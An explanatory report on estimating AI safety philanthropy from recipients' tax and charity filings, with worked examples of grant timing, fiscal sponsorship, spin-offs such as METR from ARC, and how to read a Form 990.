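# Estimating AI safety spending from the tax and charity filings of the organizations that receive the money

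## What recipients' filings can show that funders' announcements cannot

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, up to and including human extinction. The companies that build AI systems pay for part of this work, and philanthropy pays for much of the rest. Since about 2016, the dominant philanthropic funder has been Open Philanthropy, which advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023.

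Most totals for AI safety philanthropy are funder-side estimates, built from the grants that funders announce or list in their databases. A recipient-side estimate adds up what the organizations doing the work report receiving or spending. In the United States, the main source is Form 990, the public return that most tax-exempt organizations file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). British charities and companies file accounts with their own regulators. The two totals can differ widely in a single year, but over a long enough period they ought to agree, since someone receives every dollar granted.

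### The trail of one grant

Suppose a donor gives a foundation $3 million in 2022. In November 2023 the foundation awards the whole sum to a small research laboratory, to be paid in installments of $1 million each January from 2024 to 2026. Because the laboratory needs time to hire, it spends $0.6 million in 2024 and $1.2 million in each of the next two years. In 2025 it pays five researchers $200,000 each, benefits included, and spends the other $200,000 on rent and computing.

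| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor gives to foundation | 3.0 | | | | |
| Foundation awards grant | | 3.0 | | | |
| Foundation pays | | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Laboratory records income | | 3.0 | | | |
| Laboratory spends | | | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Laboratory's net assets at year end | 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

The amount of AI safety funding in 2024 depends on how it is counted. It was zero by award or by recorded income, $1 million by payment, and $0.6 million by spending. All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The award reflects what the foundation decided, so it suits a study of the foundation's priorities. Payments measure the cash that left the foundation. Recorded income measures what the laboratory could count on when it planned its hiring, and spending comes closest to the amount of work done in the year.

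The public announcement of a grant can come later than the award. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff usually draft a text, the grant's investigator approves it, and the grantee sometimes reviews it. Publication may then wait for the grantee's press release or for a backlog to clear, and staff sometimes put several grants on a single page. Dating grants by when their pages went up therefore adds another delay to the record.

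The income row shows contributions, which are the gifts and grants that an organization records as income in a year, whether or not the cash has arrived. Under the American standard, FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-08* (2018), an organization records an unconditional contribution at once and a conditional one only when it has overcome the barriers to receiving the money. So the laboratory records $3 million in 2023, before it has received any cash. At the end of 2024 it holds $0.4 million in cash and $2 million in promises, which together make up its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). If the foundation had instead made the second and third payments depend on measurable results, and had kept the right to withhold them, the laboratory would have recorded $1 million in 2023 and the rest as it met each condition.

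The year in which a grant appears also depends on the recipient's accounting method. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, an organization on the accrual method, which records income when it is earned or promised, may discount a three-year pledge to its present value and report that amount in the first year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the laboratory would show about $2.89 million in 2023 and the remaining $0.11 million over the following two years. On the cash method, it would show $1 million a year, as the payments arrived. The figures also follow the organization's own tax year, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990*. If the laboratory closed its books each June, the November 2023 award would fall in the twelve months ending in June 2024, which this report calls fiscal year 2024.

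Expenses are all the costs an organization records in a year, including grants it makes to others, or "grants out". If the laboratory had given its spare $200,000 in 2025 to a university team instead of spending it on rent and computing, its expenses would still be $1.2 million, but $200,000 of that would be grants out. The university would also report the $200,000 as an expense when it spent it, so adding the two organizations' expenses would give $1.4 million for $1.2 million of work. Subtracting grants out from expenses gives an organization's own spending, $1 million for the laboratory, which an estimator can add across organizations without counting money twice.

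### The Center for AI Safety's grants

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a $5,160,000 award, dated November 2022, to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does technical research and builds up the field. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists a second award, of $4,025,729, dated April 2023. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from tax returns, lists two grants that Good Ventures Foundation paid the Center in 2023, totaling $9,185,729, exactly the sum of the two awards. Counting by award date rather than payment date would therefore put $5.16 million of the total in 2022 instead of 2023.

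A third award is harder to assign to a year and a payer. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records $1,866,559 for about one year of operations. If the Center spent it evenly from October, roughly $1.4 million paid for work in 2024, but a total based on funders' records would count all of it in 2023. The grant also does not appear under Good Ventures Foundation's name in the Grantable list. Another organization may have paid it, in which case anyone who checked only Good Ventures' returns would conclude that the Center never received the money.

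Grantable lists nine payers that gave the Center a total of $13.0 million in 2023 and 2024, 71 percent of it from Good Ventures. Of the remaining $3.8 million, $2.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds charitable accounts for many donors, and some of that could be Open Philanthropy's money. But OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333, which a count limited to Open Philanthropy's grants would miss. Even a complete list of payers' returns would leave out individuals who gave directly, because individuals don't file public returns of their gifts.

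### What the second count adds and where it is blind

Those direct gifts do enter the recipient's own figure for contributions, which is the main reason to count from the recipient's side. If a laboratory reports $5 million in contributions and the known grants to it total $3 million, then the other $2 million came from donors who published nothing, or the two figures cover different periods. The filing establishes that the money exists but not who gave it, since the public copy of a charity's return normally omits donors' names. Large funders also leave such gaps. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants but makes exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for instance for grantees in sensitive political or legal environments.

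Recipients' filings also give a better picture of when money is spent, because they record expenses in the year the organization incurred them. A total built from recipients' own spending therefore follows the timing of the work rather than the funder's schedule of awards. For example, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A funder-side estimate can include the full $36 million immediately, in a single year. Redwood's filings will spread it over the years in which Redwood spends it, but they will become public only long afterwards.

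Some AI safety spending can never be identified from filings. AI companies pay their safety researchers from their own funds and file no charity return that would show the cost separately. When a project has a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and spends money on its behalf, the project's spending is included in the sponsor's totals. Form 990 has no line for AI safety, so an organization that works on both AI and pandemics reports one set of expenses for the two. Unpaid work is also missing. The IRS tells organizations to leave volunteer time out of revenue and to count donated property, but not donated services, as in-kind contributions. A young group that relies on volunteers will therefore look smaller in its return than it is.

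Political spending is a newer gap in Form 990 data, because political committees report to the Federal Election Commission instead. In October 2026, Curi (2026) described AI safety money entering the American midterm campaign in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Two days later, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) called AI safety political committees a major funding force in the race. Whether these committees' money belongs in a total for AI safety depends on the question, but an estimator who includes it must get it from election filings and check that no nonprofit has already reported the same dollars as a grant.

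### Earlier counts from the recipients' side

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017) is an early estimate of this type, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. The Centre's page has no byline, and some later writers credit the Centre itself, but the research group AI Impacts reprinted the paper on 20 February 2017 as a guest post by Seb Farquhar. The totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California accounted for nearly all the spending in 2014. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had explicit AI safety programs.

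Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. If only some of an organization's projects had this aim, the estimate counted a proportional share of its budget. The estimate left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, regardless of how useful that work might be, so a wider definition would have given a larger total.

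Farquhar tried to count money when the work was done. This was hard for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had awarded a round of research grants in 2015, mostly to academics. He assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and 32 percent later, partly because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. The percentages came from aggregate data and could be wrong for any one grant. But the choice of date mattered a great deal, because Elon Musk's gift to the Institute, which Campos and Schiff put at $10 million, was about three times the whole field's spending in 2015 by Farquhar's count. A series based on funders' giving that included the gift in that year would have shown a spike and then perhaps a collapse, while the work itself was growing steadily.

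Regranted money needed a separate rule because it can be counted twice. Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded a strategic research centre, SAIRC, through the Future of Life Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute ran it. Farquhar listed SAIRC once, as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute, which did the work. This follows the same principle as counting each organization's own spending, though Farquhar warned that the field had enough regranting for some double counting to remain.

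The industry figures are the weakest. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time went to AI safety and multiplied by $300,000 per person, including overheads and computing. Google DeepMind probably had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016. At that rate they would cost $0.9 to $1.2 million over a full year, which is large compared with a field total of $6.56 million. Under this method, a change of employer also appears as growth in spending. When a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the modeled cost rose roughly tenfold, though the amount of research may have hardly changed.

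The 2017 estimate counted spending by recipients, but it relied on budgets, which are only plans, and on assumptions and conversations. Farquhar had no 2017 figure for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that might have accounted for more than a tenth of all spending, and put $1 million in the charts because it had spent $920,000 in 2015. The forecast also relied on guesses about how fast new centres could hire, which Farquhar had not checked with the centres. Tax returns for those years are now public, so an estimator could replace many of the guesses about American organizations with recorded expenses.

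Other writers have used recipients' figures for different purposes. The *2018 AI safety literature review and charity comparison* compared each organization's research output with its budget to judge which ones gave donors the most for their money. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, though one reader replied that the list was missing dozens of organizations. A headcount avoids the problem of grant timing, but converting it to spending requires an assumed cost per person, and the total depends heavily on that assumption. 1,100 people would cost $330 million a year at Farquhar's industry rate and $165 million at half that rate.

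The most ambitious attempt so far dates from spring 2026. A contractor for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, spent several weeks trying to find every research, policy and training organization in the field and to determine or estimate each one's headcount and yearly spending. Nearly all the evidence was public. The data describe the field just before a large inflow of money in 2026. MATS owns the data, and the contractor left the totals for a formal report that MATS planned to publish later that year.

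The contractor had trouble avoiding double counting and deciding what to include. The same people held senior positions at several organizations, often because they had funded them, so adding up staff lists counted some people more than once. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers. Part of its budget is therefore other organizations' money that passes through it, and part is unrelated to AI. At Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, between 10 and 25 percent of funding and effort goes to people working on AI risk, by the contractor's figures. An estimate that uses the top of that range counts two and a half times as much spending from Non-Trivial as one that uses the bottom.

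## Finding the filing that contains an organization's money: legal entities and fiscal sponsors

Lists of AI safety organizations usually give their public names, but tax returns use legal names, and the two often differ. For example, Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money on to small projects, has the legal name Manifold for Charity. Someone who searches the Center for AI Safety's funders for "Manifund" will find nothing, although Grantable lists $190,000 from Manifold for Charity in 2024. Before adding up spending, an estimator has to work out which legal entity held each organization's money in each year and where that entity filed.

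### From a name to a registration number

In the United States, a researcher can find a legal entity's filings by its Employer Identification Number (EIN). The IRS assigns one to each entity, which normally keeps it through a change of name. Many charities print their EIN on a donation or transparency page. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has a page titled *Transparency*, which gives its EIN as 81-4820272. The page also gives a registration number with the Dutch tax authority, so a list that combines American and Dutch registers could easily include BERI twice.

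An estimator can use the EIN to find an organization's returns in Nonprofit Explorer, a free database run by the news organization ProPublica, and compare the mission, officers and dates with what the organization publishes about itself. An address is weak evidence of a match, since BERI, the Alignment Research Center and the AI testing organization METR are separate charities that all give addresses in Covina, California.

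An organization can have money even if a search for its filing finds nothing. ProPublica's database leaves out organizations with less than $50,000 in revenue, which need only send the IRS an electronic postcard, according to the notes on its *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page. A larger organization may be missing because another charity files for it, or because it is foreign or a company.

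| Where the money appears | Example | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's own Form 990 | METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | from 2024 |
| A sponsor's Form 990 | Epoch, which studies trends in AI | 2022 to 2024 |
| A foreign filing | 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | from 2025, in the UK |
| No charity filing | Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools | from 2023 |

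The table needs a column for years because organizations move between the rows. Elicit began inside Ought, an American charity that did alignment research. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company in September 2023 and transferred most of its staff. Ought still exists and has an EIN, but its returns no longer cover that work. In a comment on the notes, Austin Chen estimated from those returns that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime, and said it had since sold its Elicit shares for $8 million in cash. An estimator who treated Ought's revenue as AI safety funding would count the proceeds of that sale as a large donation.

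Some organizations have almost no money of their own to find in any register. According to the same notes, CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI institutions and experts that represents China in talks on AI risk, has no staff and almost no budget. Its member institutions presumably pay for the work, so the network's own entry should be close to zero.

### METR's separation from the Alignment Research Center

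METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity that does theoretical research on aligning AI systems with human interests. METR's *Updates* lists the plan to separate under 19 September 2023 and the new name under 4 December 2023. It also describes 2023 as METR's first full year of operation.

METR's first Form 990, however, covers 2024. METR ended that year with net assets of $5,404,631, equal to its surplus for the year, so the new entity had started 2024 with no net assets. The team's 2023 spending is in ARC's return. Lucidodata's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces the pay table for 2023, which includes Elizabeth Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, both of whom METR was paying a year later.

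ARC then gave METR $4,553,935 for the stated purpose of "program spin-off," according to Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*. The figures below combine that grant with the expenses in Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* and in METR's own return.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's expenses | 6.27 | 9.05 |
| ARC's grant to METR | 0 | 4.55 |
| ARC's own spending | 6.27 | 4.50 |
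| METR's expenses | – | 8.23 |
| Both, adding expenses | 6.27 | 17.29 |
| Both, adding own spending | 6.27 | 12.73 |

ARC and METR's combined expenses almost tripled from 2023 to 2024, but their combined own spending roughly doubled, assuming METR made no large grants of its own. Of the increase in combined expenses, $4.55 million was money that ARC transferred to METR. ARC's expenses are also misleading on their own, because they rose by 44 percent while its own spending fell by 28 percent.

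The 2024 figures for each organization are less reliable than their sum, because staff moved partway through the year. METR's return shows that a related organization paid six of METR's people a total of $457,601 in 2024. That organization was evidently ARC, since the $94,127 for Kyle Scott matches ARC's pay table to the dollar. This pay was between 22 and 40 percent of each person's total for the year, which would fit a move to METR's payroll in the spring. ARC's $4.50 million therefore probably includes several months of METR's work.

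An estimator who didn't know about the separation could still notice it from a first return with no opening balance, a single grant that makes up half of another charity's expenses, and the same people in both organizations' pay tables.

Websites that summarize returns save a lot of time, but they make mistakes. Kindora dates ARC's grant to 2025, while Grantable places it in the 2024 return and Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists ARC among METR's funders in 2024. Lucidodata shows ARC's 2023 expenses as $0. Kindora and Grantable both label ARC's return a Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations, although Kindora's text describes ARC as a public charity. Filtering out foundations by that label would exclude ARC. Figures that matter are worth checking against the return itself.

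### The Center for AI Safety's action fund

US law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity can lobby. Some charities therefore set up a second organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby more freely but can't offer its donors a tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is one of these. Its EIN is 93-2442608, while the Center for AI Safety's is 88-1751310, so a search for the Center's EIN won't find the Action Fund.

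According to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, the fund was formed in July 2023 and spent $139,139 in the rest of that year. Siviq's line-by-line copy of the fund's 2024 return shows $3,577,153 in revenue and $2,394,762 in expenses. Impala puts the Center for AI Safety's own 2024 spending at $7.2 million. The two organizations together spent about $9.6 million that year, so an estimate that included only the Center would miss a quarter of the total.

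The fund's return does little to link it to the Center. The fund answered "no" to the question about related organizations, even though its president, Dan Hendrycks, also runs the Center. That answer may be correct, because the IRS's test depends on control and a shared leader may not be enough to meet it. But the fund also reported that it was included in consolidated audited statements, which combine the accounts of two or more organizations. An estimator should look for action funds by searching for similar names and shared officers, and treat a "no" on the form as inconclusive.

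The fund's spending grew 17-fold between its first two returns, but the first covers less than six months, so the ratio means little. Much of the increase still looks like new activity. In 2024 the fund paid $501,237 in lobbying fees and co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. METR, by contrast, had existed for some time before it filed anything. The fund's secretary worked 15 hours a week in 2023 and received no pay from the fund, so someone else may have paid for a small part of its early work.

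### Two ways to sponsor a project

A fiscal sponsor lets a project raise tax-deductible donations without tax-exempt status of its own. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common arrangements.

Under the comprehensive arrangement, or Model A, the project is legally a program of the sponsor. Its staff are the sponsor's employees, its assets belong to the sponsor, and the sponsor's board has the final say. The sponsor generally charges a fee of 10 to 15 percent of donations. Under a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project is a separate body that manages its own affairs. The sponsor accepts donations for it, keeps 4 to 9 percent, and passes on the rest as grants, sometimes only as reimbursement for costs the project has already paid.

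In both cases the sponsor reports the donations on its own Form 990, as the D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center explains, because donors make the gifts in the sponsor's name. The two cases differ in how the sponsor reports expenses. Suppose donors give $1 million for a project, and the sponsor pays it all out within the year.

| | Project inside the sponsor (fee 12%) | Separate project (fee 6%) |
|---|---|---|
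| Sponsor's contributions | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fee the sponsor keeps | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Sponsor's salaries, rent and other costs | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Sponsor's grants out | $0 | $940,000 |
| Sponsor's own spending | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |

Under Model A, the project's $880,000 is combined with the sponsor's other spending on salaries, travel and rent. The fee isn't a separate expense on the return, because the project is part of the sponsor and the fee only moves money within it. Any unspent donations stay in the sponsor's net assets, where they can make the sponsor look richer than it is.

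Model C creates a different problem, because a sponsor's own spending excludes its grants to other organizations. If the project files nothing, the total omits $940,000 of work. The remedy is to check whether each grantee has a filing and add back the grants to those that don't.

Fiscal sponsors are hard to identify because Form 990 doesn't require charities to say whether they are sponsors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023) notes that sponsors report their finances in aggregate and that their projects have no comparable duty to disclose. Social Impact Commons and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (2023) counted 12,184 projects and $2.6 billion at just 100 sponsors, most of it in fields far from AI.

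### Epoch's years inside Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities is an American research charity that works on subjects including animal welfare and AI policy, and also sponsors outside projects. When Epoch launched in 2022, it named Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Rethink Priorities still sponsored Epoch in 2024, according to its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*. Epoch later became an independent charity, and Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* now lists it as a former project.

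To classify a sponsorship arrangement, it is more useful to know who employs the staff than who makes the decisions. Rethink Priorities offers to hire a sponsored project's team as its own employees and run their payroll. The money for projects that accept will appear as it does under Model A, even though their founders keep decision-making authority, which resembles Model C.

Impala's *Rethink Priorities* reproduces the program descriptions from the 2023 return. The program that houses sponsored projects is listed as costing $3.4 million, but its description gives the projects' direct costs as $5.1 million. Perhaps a British affiliate paid some of the difference, or perhaps some costs are in another program. The animal welfare program's description, for example, also lists the launch of the Insect Institute, one of the sponsored projects, as its own work. Neither figure measures AI safety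 spending, because the named projects include the Insect Institute and the Insect Welfare Research Society as well as Epoch and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

Epoch's income is easier to find than its spending. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists four grants from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and April 2024, totaling $13.2 million ($1,960,000, $188,558, $6,922,565 and $4,132,488). Epoch's next large grant, $8.5 million, came in April 2025. If the $13.2 million had to last the 34 months until then, Epoch could have spent about $4.7 million a year.

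That rate is probably too high for the early years. Rethink Priorities expected the seven projects it supported in 2024 to spend a total of $6.45 million. If Epoch spent $4.7 million of that, only $1.75 million would be left for the other six, including Apollo. More likely, Epoch was still growing and saved part of its grants. A reasonable estimate for 2024 would put Epoch below $4.7 million and keep the total for all seven projects at $6.45 million.

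Rethink Priorities, now a fiscal sponsor, was once a sponsored project itself. Rethink Charity's *fiscal sponsorship* mentions it as a past project and lists two AI safety groups, AI Safety Support and Nonlinear, in a later cohort. An estimator who goes back far enough will have to look for Rethink Priorities' early finances in Rethink Charity's return.

### BERI and Manifund

BERI's returns resemble those of a Model A sponsor. In 2022 it had revenue of $6.9 million and expenses of $3.4 million, according to Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In 2023 it made only two grants, totaling $66,000, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI supports research groups mainly by paying for staff and services itself, so almost all of its expenses count as its own spending, even where another organization directed the work.

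The pay table shows some of this. Lucidodata's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists co-directors of the MATS program among BERI's best-paid employees in 2023, one of them on $155,000. Part of MATS Research's history is therefore in BERI's returns, although it now operates separately. An estimate that took MATS's 2023 budget from its own publications and also counted BERI in full would include those salaries twice.

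Manifund is closer to Model C. It takes 5 percent of donations and grants out most of the rest. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* shows 24 grants in 2024, totaling $1.6 million. Many go to projects that never file, so an estimator can't subtract them all from Manifund's spending. The $190,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety should be counted under the Center, but a grant to an unincorporated group of researchers appears in no other filing and should stay in Manifund's total.

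The amount of money reported under fiscal sponsors is likely to grow. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund invites employees of AI companies to fund part of their own grant budgets while it handles fiscal sponsorship and payments. Each employee who does so will add to the contributions Manifund reports without creating a new filer.

### When independence looks like growth

Suppose a sponsor spends $12 million a year: $3 million on an AI safety project, $3 million on the sponsor's own AI work and $6 million on animal welfare. The next year the project becomes an independent charity with the same staff and budget, and nothing else changes.

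| $ million | Before | After | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual AI safety spending | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| Estimate that leaves the sponsor out | 0 | 3.0 | from nothing |
| Estimate that counts 50% of the sponsor both years | 6.0 | 7.5 | 25% |

Leaving out the sponsor makes the project seem to start in its second year. The error in the last row is easier to miss. The sponsor's AI share was half in the first year, but after the project leaves, only $3 million of the sponsor's remaining $9 million is for AI. An estimator who still uses 50 percent counts $4.5 million for the sponsor, then adds the project's $3 million.

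Effective Ventures went through this on a larger scale. It began in 2011 as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. In *EV updates*, Effective Ventures set out its plan to make all its projects independent. Giving What We Can left on 31 August 2024 and set up charities in Britain and the United States. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had completed its own exit, with two new British entities: 80,000 Hours Limited, which runs the services, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a charity that handles donations. A count of organizations that file accounts would show several new ones in 2024 and 2025, although the two projects were more than ten years old.

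The umbrella organization called itself the Centre for Effective Altruism until September 2022. Since then the name has referred only to one of its projects, which organizes conferences and supports local groups. Accounts for 2021 under that name therefore include 80,000 Hours, but a 2023 budget under that name doesn't.

The simplest way to avoid counting false growth is to add together the spending of the sponsor and its former projects for the year before and the year after a separation. If the combined total barely changes, the new filer has added little to the field's spending.

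### Recovering a project's own figures

The first thing to check for a sponsored project is the program description in the sponsor's return, because a large project sometimes has its own entry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that grew out of a department of Rethink Priorities. IAPS's *Governance* describes it as a sponsored project accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS has its own entry in Rethink Priorities' 2023 return, at $1.5 million. Epoch had no entry of its own because Rethink Priorities grouped it with the other sponsored projects.

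A sponsor's audited accounts can be more detailed. Their notes often list the money restricted to each project, with the balance at the start of the year, new gifts and the amount spent. The accounts are harder to get because Nonprofit Explorer has audits only for organizations that spent at least $750,000 of federal money in a year, so the estimator usually has to find them on the sponsor's website or ask for them.

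The project may also publish a budget or a list of donors, though a donor list shows income rather than spending. The current version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* leaves out donations under $70,000, though these are probably a small part of Epoch's total. If a budget includes the sponsor's fee, an estimator who also counts the sponsor's administrative costs will count the fee twice.

A grant's title often names the project even when the money went to its sponsor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* records $600,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in a 2024 funding round, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. Epoch lists a gift of the same size from Tallinn in January 2025, which is almost certainly the same money. An estimator would assign this grant to Rethink Priorities if sorting by receiving charity, or to Epoch if sorting by title. Either method can work, but the estimator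 has to use the same one throughout.

Whichever source supplies the project's figure, the same amount has to come out of the sponsor's total.

### Organizations that work only partly on AI safety

Even after sponsored projects are removed, some organizations work only partly on AI safety. A workable rule is to include such an organization only if reducing severe harm from AI is part of its stated mission or the purpose of a distinct program, and then to count a share of its own spending. If the return gives the program's cost, as it does for IAPS, the best basis is that cost plus a proportional part of the overheads. Otherwise, the estimator can use the proportion of staff time or project budgets devoted to AI safety in the same year. If neither is available, the estimator should enter a range and carry both ends through to the total.

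The AI share has to be measured in money, because counting projects can give a very different answer. Three of the eight sponsored or incubated projects in Rethink Priorities' 2023 return worked wholly or partly on AI: Epoch, Apollo and the Existential Risk Alliance. That is 38 percent of the projects, which would be $1.3 million of the $3.4 million program if every project spent the same amount. If Epoch and Apollo were the most expensive projects, which seems likely, the true share was well above 38 percent.

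The next table shows how much these choices matter. ARC, METR, the Center for AI Safety and its action fund count in full, at their 2024 spending. For Rethink Priorities, whose three program lines totaled $6.8 million in 2023, the low case counts only IAPS and the high case adds every sponsored project. BERI's range is an assumption applied to its 2022 expenses. Non-Trivial has the same range as the MATS contractor, applied to an invented budget of $1 million. Because the figures come from different years, their sum isn't an estimate for any single year.

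| $ million | Spending | Share counted | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, METR, the Center and its action fund | 22.3 | 100% | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Rethink Priorities, three programs | 6.8 | 22–72% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| BERI | 3.4 | 40–90% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Non-Trivial | 1.0 | 10–25% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 33.5 | | 25.3 | 30.5 |

The high total is about a fifth above the low one. Rethink Priorities accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap and Non-Trivial for about 3 percent, even though Non-Trivial's share is very uncertain. It therefore makes sense to spend a day on the accounts of a large mixed organization, but to use the middle of the range for a small one. Counting every organization in full would give $33.5 million, which includes a good deal of spending on work about insects and farmed fish.

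Applying a percentage to the finances of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, is not a safe way to estimate its AI safety spending. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest return. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, of which $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. It awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations that year. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI.

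Searching the IRS's data for "AI" and adding up the assets of every match would give a total more than 5,000 times the table's, nearly all of it from this one filer. Even 0.1 percent of the foundation's assets would be $167 million. Those assets are a claim on a company's future value, and nobody has yet spent them on safety research. Adding the foundation's $41 million in grants instead of its assets would still more than double the table's total, mostly with money for other causes.

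It is better to leave out the OpenAI Foundation's assets and investment gains and to count its safety grants where the recipients report them. The $333,333 it gave the Center for AI Safety in 2024 is already part of the Center's income, listed under the payer name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc". The only amounts left to add are the foundation's spending on its own AI safety staff and any safety grants to recipients that file no accounts.

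## Reading a Form 990 and choosing the right figure

After identifying the legal entity that held an organization's money, an estimator needs to get that entity's return and take the right number from it. How much the return contains depends mainly on the organization's size. The table uses the current IRS thresholds, which have the same dollar limits as an IRS (2018) fact sheet, so the thresholds don't change partway through a series that starts in 2018.

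| Organization | Form | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts normally $50,000 or less | 990-N, the electronic postcard | Name and contact details, but no finances |
| Gross receipts under $200,000 and total assets under $500,000 | 990-EZ, the short form | Total revenue, expenses and net assets, with little detail |
| Gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or total assets of $500,000 or more | Full Form 990 | The parts and schedules described below |
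| Private foundation of any size | 990-PF | Finances, grants paid and large donors' names |

Gross receipts can be much larger than revenue, because they include the full price of any investments sold, while revenue includes only the gain. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists gross receipts of $2,311,264 and revenue of $1,534,913. A small group that sells donated shares may have to file the full Form 990 for the year of the sale, because the sale raises its gross receipts.

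Leaving out the postcard filers lowers an estimate only slightly. A hundred groups at the $50,000 limit would take in $5 million a year, which is less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spends. Short-form filers are worth including, but the 990-EZ has a single line for all grants. Charities report the total cost of their programs on it, but they don't split each type of expense among programs, management and fundraising as they do on the full form.

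A private foundation usually has one main donor, such as a family or a company. Its 990-PF is most useful for checking what a funder paid. According to the IRS's *Are there any exceptions to the requirement to file Form 990?*, some church-affiliated and governmental organizations don't have to file annual returns. A research center at a state university may therefore have no return of its own.

### Where to find returns

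The IRS releases electronically filed returns as XML files that label each line of the form, so an estimator can automatically extract the same line from hundreds of organizations' returns. For a few dozen organizations, ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer is easier, because it shows the main figures year by year and links to the documents. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, for example, has figures for every year from 2010 to 2024 but only the documents for 2001 to 2009. ProPublica warns that its figures may not reflect an amended return. Two download links for the same year can mean that the organization filed again, so both are worth opening.

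Many organizations also post their returns themselves, and some add audited financial statements. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has audits for 2016 onward and accountants' reviews, which involve less checking, for 2012 to 2015. An organization that posts nothing must still let the public inspect its return, so an estimator can ask for a copy.

### The parts of the return

| Part of the form | What it contains | MIRI in 2024 |
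|---|---|---|
| Part I, summary | Totals for this year and the year before | Revenue $1.53 million, expenses $6.51 million |
| Part III, programs | The largest programs and their costs | Research $3.25 million, outreach $1.76 million |
| Part VIII, revenue | Gifts, fees, investment income and sales, on separate lines | Gifts $0.60 million |
| Part IX, expenses | Costs by type, split among programs, management and fundraising | Management and fundraising $1.50 million |
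| Part X, balance sheet | Assets, debts and net assets | Net assets $15.24 million |
| Part XI, reconciliation | Changes in net assets outside revenue and expenses | Unrealized investment gains $0.56 million |

The summary also lists the previous year's totals, so if a return is missing, an estimator can take its totals from the next one. For example, MIRI's 2024 return lists 2023 revenue of $1,863,044 and expenses of $6,882,810, which match ProPublica's figures for 2023.

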